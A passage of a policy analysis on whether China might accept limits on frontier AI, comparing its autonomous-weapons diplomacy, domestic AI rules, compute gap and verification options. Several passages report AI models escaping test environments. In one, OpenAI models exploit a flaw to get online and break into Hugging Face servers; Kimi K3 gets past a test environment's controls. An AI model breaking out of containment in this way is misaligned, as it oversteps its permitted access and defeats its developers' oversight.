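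| Nuclear understanding, 2024 | Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | None | United States | None | Automatic retaliation |
| Action plan, 2025 | None | All AI | None | All countries, ideally | Proposes risk tests | Nothing definite |
| Safety frameworks, 2025 and 2026 | Advice on development and use | All AI, graded by risk | None | None | Domestic, still incomplete | Little, since they are voluntary |
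| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | None; provides for alerts | "Incidents", undefined | None | United States | None | Some secrecy, if China uses it |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Military action without people | Perhaps only "major" operations | None reported | United States | None reported | Nothing it is known to want |
| Sun's principles, 2026 | Weapons outside human control | "Relevant" systems | None | All countries, ideally | None | Nothing it is known to want |

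A government unwilling to limit frontier AI could have made nearly all of these statements, so they should raise a reader's estimate of China's willingness only slightly. The nuclear understanding should raise it a little more. The frameworks are weak evidence of willingness but better evidence that people in the Chinese government take loss of control seriously. That concern would make a future limit more likely, though a government that believes a technology is dangerous may still want to have it first.

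### What China requires at home

China has placed regulatory burdens on its AI companies, mostly since 2023. Its rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August that year, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August, when regulators gave the first approvals. By 2025 they had registered several hundred services.

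The assessments are mainly about content. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce material that incites subversion. In February 2024 TC260 told companies how to test for this. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The risks include subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, but not a model escaping its developers' control.

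Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. The labels help against fraud and fake news and help the authorities trace rumours, but they don't limit what a model can do.

The rules on generative AI do not apply to anyone who develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. The regulator added this exemption after companies and scholars complained that the first draft, published in April 2023, would hold the industry back. The exemption matters for frontier AI because some of the dangers arise before release. In its new framework, the committee describes models that broke out of test environments during evaluations, which registration does not cover.

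Since December 2023, a binding measure has required institutions to put certain research projects through an ethics review. These include projects on highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that endanger safety or health, and on models that can mobilize public opinion. The institution's own committee reviews the project first, and outside experts then give a second opinion. The measure sets no threshold for computing power or dangerous abilities, but it shows that China is willing in principle to regulate the development of AI as well as its use.

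In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by an agent, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. These guidelines are closer than the content rules to what the Bletchley Declaration means by safety, but both concern products in use.

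A general AI law could go further, but China has been slow to produce one. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was speeding up "research" on broader AI legislation.

China mostly did not accept these costs for the sake of safety, if safety means preventing catastrophe. Like the party's insistence on commanding its own army, the rules that cost companies the most serve political control. The party would probably have wanted these rules even if nobody had worried about dangerous AI.

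China's rules for chatbots are still relevant, because a regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market for its answers about Tiananmen Square could do the same for its answers about pathogens. Few governments have a system for doing this. The record since 2023 shows that the Chinese government can restrain its companies, though critics of its promises sometimes assume that it either can't or won't. The record doesn't show whether it would do so for safety. The best evidence of that would be a leading Chinese model that regulators held back because it was too good at something dangerous, especially if an American rival had already released an equivalent.

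### Where the weapons pattern recurs

China's use of "human control" is as vague for AI in general as it is for autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks. China has applied the phrase to AI in general for three years without specifying a level of autonomy or capability at which control would be lost.

China has also repeated its conditions in a softer form. It wants an AI framework that all countries help to build and broadly accept. China has a fair argument, since a rule written by two or three rich countries would leave out most of the people it affected. But most countries can't build a frontier model, and a government that insists on waiting for them could delay limits for a long time.

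China's domestic rules also reflect its preference for limiting use over development. They apply when a company provides a service to the public, much as China's 2018 offer applied when an army used a weapon. The ethics reviews are a partial exception.

China has never proposed to ban any class of AI model, which is the biggest difference from its position on autonomous weapons. Analysts can criticize the narrow definition in its Geneva weapons pledge, but it has offered no definition for AI models that they could criticize in the same way. Its position on AI models therefore has less substance than the weapons pledge, although it is arguably more candid.

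The setting also differs, because in talks between two governments China can't rely on a third to object. China agreed to both the nuclear understanding and the incident channel, which were bilateral and would not exist if it had refused.

The channel may soon test how seriously China takes its pledges. In August 2026, according to Reuters, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. China and the United States agreed on the channel a month later. If a Chinese laboratory has a similar accident in private, Beijing will have to choose between warning Washington and keeping an embarrassing secret. An early and accurate warning would be better evidence of China's commitment than further speeches about human control.

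## Whether the weapons case carries over to frontier AI

Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, is also the ministry's senior official for AI affairs, according to The Straits Times. Habits from the weapons talks, such as endorsing human control without defining it, could therefore easily carry over to talks on frontier AI. But the two technologies differ in what a government gives up by limiting them, whom they endanger and how easily others could detect cheating. Some of these differences probably make China more likely to accept a binding limit on frontier AI, while others make it less likely.

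### Analysts who make the comparison

Few analysts have argued in print that the Geneva talks predict anything about frontier AI. The boldest claim comes from Electe's business newsletter. *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026), published seven months before the November conference, forecast that the weapons treaty would fail and called the reason "the best predictor" of how global AI regulation will go over the next decade. The conference did end without a treaty.

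If the talks stalled because any party can block a decision, we can infer little from them about a deal between two governments. We can infer much more if they stalled because strong armies won't give up useful weapons, since frontier AI is probably more useful to a government than any drone.

Researchers at disarmament institutes make narrower claims. In *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025), SIPRI treats the talks as a test of whether states can jointly govern new technologies of warfare, and expects the choices made there to shape the regulation of military AI more broadly. It does not extend this argument to civilian models. Uppsala University (2026) published a commentary on lessons from the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which a group of states negotiated outside the CCW. Those states committed to a shared goal before negotiating and set a two-year deadline.

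Making an agreement without the major powers would help less with frontier AI. A ban on cluster bombs does some good even if the largest armies stay out, because many smaller countries owned the bombs too. An agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

Nobody seems to have published a full case against the comparison, but Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI offers the start of one. He writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that diplomats spent a decade looking at AI and security almost exclusively through autonomous weapons, then came to see in 2023 that AI could affect peace in many other ways. If autonomous weapons were too small a part of the subject to represent all of it, China's pledge about them may also be a poor guide to its views on other AI security issues.

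### A model can do harm before its release

An army can build a loitering munition and store it without ever firing it, so a ban on use alone would prevent most of the harm if the army obeyed it. With a frontier model, some of the danger arises before the model is used.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to find the limit of their abilities, but had barred them from direct internet access. The models exploited a flaw to get online, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, compared the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's office for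 the answers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, predicts in *The Problem* (2024) that there will be an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If it is right, a rule that allowed companies to build such a system but not to sell it would do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

There is still a reasonable case for limits on use. A second commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, from November 2026, lists harms that people caused that year with finished models, including faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on cities' water and power systems. Rules on use can cover such harms. They can also define "use" to include running powerful models inside a company. OpenAI's models were running in a test when they escaped, so a limit on that kind of use would have applied to them without forbidding anyone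 to train such models.

The line between training a model and running it is blurred, however. Developers now train many models by letting them use software tools and rewarding them when they succeed, so a model may act before its training is finished.

China's usual preference for limiting use rather than development hardly changes the chance that it would accept some limit on frontier AI, but it makes that limit less likely to cover the dangerous part. For example, the July commentary in *Qiushi* described an accident inside a laboratory and called on leading companies to be prudent in research and fit guardrails, but said the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI.

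### Loss of control would harm the owner

An autonomous weapon mainly endangers its owner's enemies, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as much as any other. Even a purely selfish government would therefore have a reason to limit it. The Communist Party might have more reason than most. In an essay that September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed a threat to the security of China's political regime among six principal risks from AI, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), a report on the news site Semafor.

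The argument works only if leaders believe strongly enough in the risk. In an invented example, two rivals each decide whether to build a very powerful AI system. Each country that builds one runs a risk, *p*, of losing control of it, in which case both countries lose 100 points. Otherwise, a country that builds alone gains 10 points and its rival loses 20. If both build safely, or neither builds, both score 0.

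If the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is more than 100 × *p*, which requires a risk below about 9 percent. If the rival builds, the average loss from holding back is 20 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p*. The average loss from building as well is 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²), because either system might escape, and this is the smaller loss as long as *p* is below 20 percent.

| Leader's estimate of the risk | Best choice |
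|---|---|
| Below about 9 percent | Build, whatever the rival does |
| Between 9 and 20 percent | Hold back only if the rival does |
| Above 20 percent | Hold back even alone |

Leaders in the middle row would sincerely make the conditional offer that Chinese officials describe in the weapons talks. A drone swarm carries almost no risk of a disaster that ruins its owner, so in this model a government would always build it. That is the best reason to think China might accept limits on frontier AI that it would refuse on weapons.

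### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, found in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing. But he added that the concern remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

The most striking evidence since then came in mid-November 2026, when the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* to find out what the leadership thinks, so its editors have less reason than diplomats to write what foreigners want to hear.

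Still, jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that the warning does not call for slowing down. It took up one sentence when *Qiushi*'s website repeated it on 27 November. Much of the rest of the text concerned deepfakes, cyberattacks, military AI and the lack of computing power in developing countries.

Other party publications have been dismissive. In June, *Qiushi*'s website republished an essay from the magazine *Hongqi Wengao* in which Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool without consciousness or values of its own. Yang argued that panic about machines replacing people is confused and could lead to strategic misjudgment. A month earlier, Yu Xiaohui, who runs a state research academy, had reminded *Qiushi*'s readers that Xi considers faster AI development a strategic question for the country.

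Official media also give space to scientists who want caution. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Chinese and American experts also discuss loss of control in unofficial talks. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Chinese participant found that many on both sides have similar concerns, whatever their politics. But experts who join such talks are probably more worried than the officials who would have to approve a limit.

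Company leaders sound less worried. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. Regulators who learn about the technology from these companies may share that view.

The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders regard loss of control as a real risk but do not rank it above the risk of falling behind. In the example, that would put most of them in the first row, perhaps near its upper edge. The danger to the owner should therefore raise the estimate only modestly for now. The increase could be much larger after a serious accident, especially one in a Chinese laboratory. An American accident might have less effect, because Chinese officials could blame American carelessness,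 as the July commentary in *Qiushi* did.

### China's place in the race

China has far less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still leave the site far behind Colossus 2.

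Two sites are weak evidence about two countries, but the supply of chips is just as lopsided. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much to use in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

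Chinese companies can get around the shortage by renting American chips in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions this way, according to the US export control agency (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure from export law, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, or 1 percent of the estimated capacity at Horinger. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to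 obtain a licence.

China might want a pause, because its companies could catch up if American ones stopped training larger models. It might also refuse one, because a pause could make its second place permanent. In September 2026 the second view seemed to prevail in Beijing. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

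China's record on arms limits is mixed. It accepted a nuclear test ban that preserved an American advantage, but it became more cautious in the autonomous weapons talks as its own programmes grew.

The type of limit probably matters more than China's rank. Freezing each country's computing capacity at its present level would preserve the American lead, and China would almost certainly refuse. A common ceiling at the size of Colossus 2 would suit China well, because no Chinese data centre is likely to come near it for years. China would be promising not to build something it probably couldn't build in that time anyway, much as it offered to ban a weapon nobody is known to have. A ceiling close to what the largest Chinese sites can manage would restrain both countries' future growth, but America would have to shut down much of what it has already built.

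Limits on what models can do would affect China sooner than limits on computing power. At least seven Chinese developers have models with formidable abilities in coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the threat they pose to American security. If China offered to accept a capability limit that its best models were about to reach, outsiders could take the offer much more seriously.

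Chip controls also give the United States something to trade, which no one had in Geneva. Permission to buy chips would be worth a lot to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until at least 2028. The article argues for keeping the controls, and many in Washington would oppose selling China chips in return for a promise to limit what it does with them.

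China's weaker position therefore does not clearly raise or lower the estimate. It makes China more likely to accept limits that restrain America first, so China's acceptance of such limits should count for less.

### Checking software and checking training runs

Large training runs leave more evidence than the software in a weapon, which an army can change overnight. The runs need thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment.

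| | Software in a weapon | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | A drone that looks the same with either kind of software | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment |
| What they need to know | Whether a person approves each target | How many chips there are and what they are computing |
| What inspectors could do | Read the code on the day of the visit | Count the chips, then monitor their work |
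| An easy way to cheat | Install the forbidden software when war begins | Spread the training over many small sites |

The Horinger estimate shows how much outsiders can learn without permission. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units on four buildings in satellite pictures and estimated how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded a group of buildings with too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. Vapour above a tower and the blur of turning fans suggested that some of the buildings were operating.

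But satellite images don't show the chips, so the researchers inferred their number and type from Huawei's sales. They estimate the site's capacity at 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The images also can't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are.

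An agreement would have to fill these gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests starting with physical inspections to identify data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for large training runs. Inspectors could leave those alone. Switching off all the chips at the rest would be very costly, so inspectors would let permitted work continue there and watch closely enough to rule out forbidden training. The weak point of this approach is distributed training, in which developers combine small clusters of chips at different sites. If that becomes practical for the largest models, inspectors will not be able to ignore small data centres.

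*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that one can fail without ruining the whole system. They include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on staff, such as protection for whistleblowers. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has had no serious testing. Few Chinese engineers seem likely to report their own government to foreign inspectors.

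A limit on large training runs would be hard to verify, but much easier to verify than a limit on the software in a drone. This should raise the estimate somewhat, since China made its largest past concessions in treaties that others could check. China would also have less reason to fear secret American violations. Its reply to a proposal for inspections would be informative whether it accepted or refused.

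Governments don't always adopt the checks available to them, however. The Uppsala commentary warns that rules on military AI could end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members in effect judge their own compliance. China has always been wary of inspectors who might spy, and its data centres hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Its standards let AI developers hire outside assessors, The Straits Times reports, but unlike Anthropic, it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Admitting foreign inspectors would be a much bigger step than either.

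### Companies are easier to restrain than an army

A ban on autonomous weapons would require China's armed forces to give up equipment their officers want, whereas a limit on frontier AI would first affect companies. Chinese regulators already decide which chatbots those companies may offer the public, and the party can put great pressure on their executives. The leading developers are also few and need scarce chips. If the leadership wanted a limit, it could probably enforce one on them faster than Washington could on American companies.

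Chinese diplomats have drawn attention to this contrast. According to Just Security, they accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies at informal UN meetings on military AI in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. The criticism was easy to make in its absence, but other governments could quote it back to China if a Chinese company caused a serious accident.

China's control over its companies has a gap, though, because the seven developers in *Red Lines* release their models' weights, the files needed to run them. No regulator can recall files that people around the world have downloaded, so an effective limit would have to apply before release, and China's current rules on generative AI do not apply at that stage.

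The PLA also buys from the AI industry, and it could adapt a general-purpose model for planning, hacking or intelligence work. The more leaders see frontier models as a military asset, the less the companies' obedience will matter, because the PLA will object to limits on the models just as it would to limits on its drones. The companies' obedience should therefore raise the estimate for civilian models and leave it almost unchanged for military ones. An offer to restrain companies but exempt military laboratories would have the same fault as China's weapons pledge.
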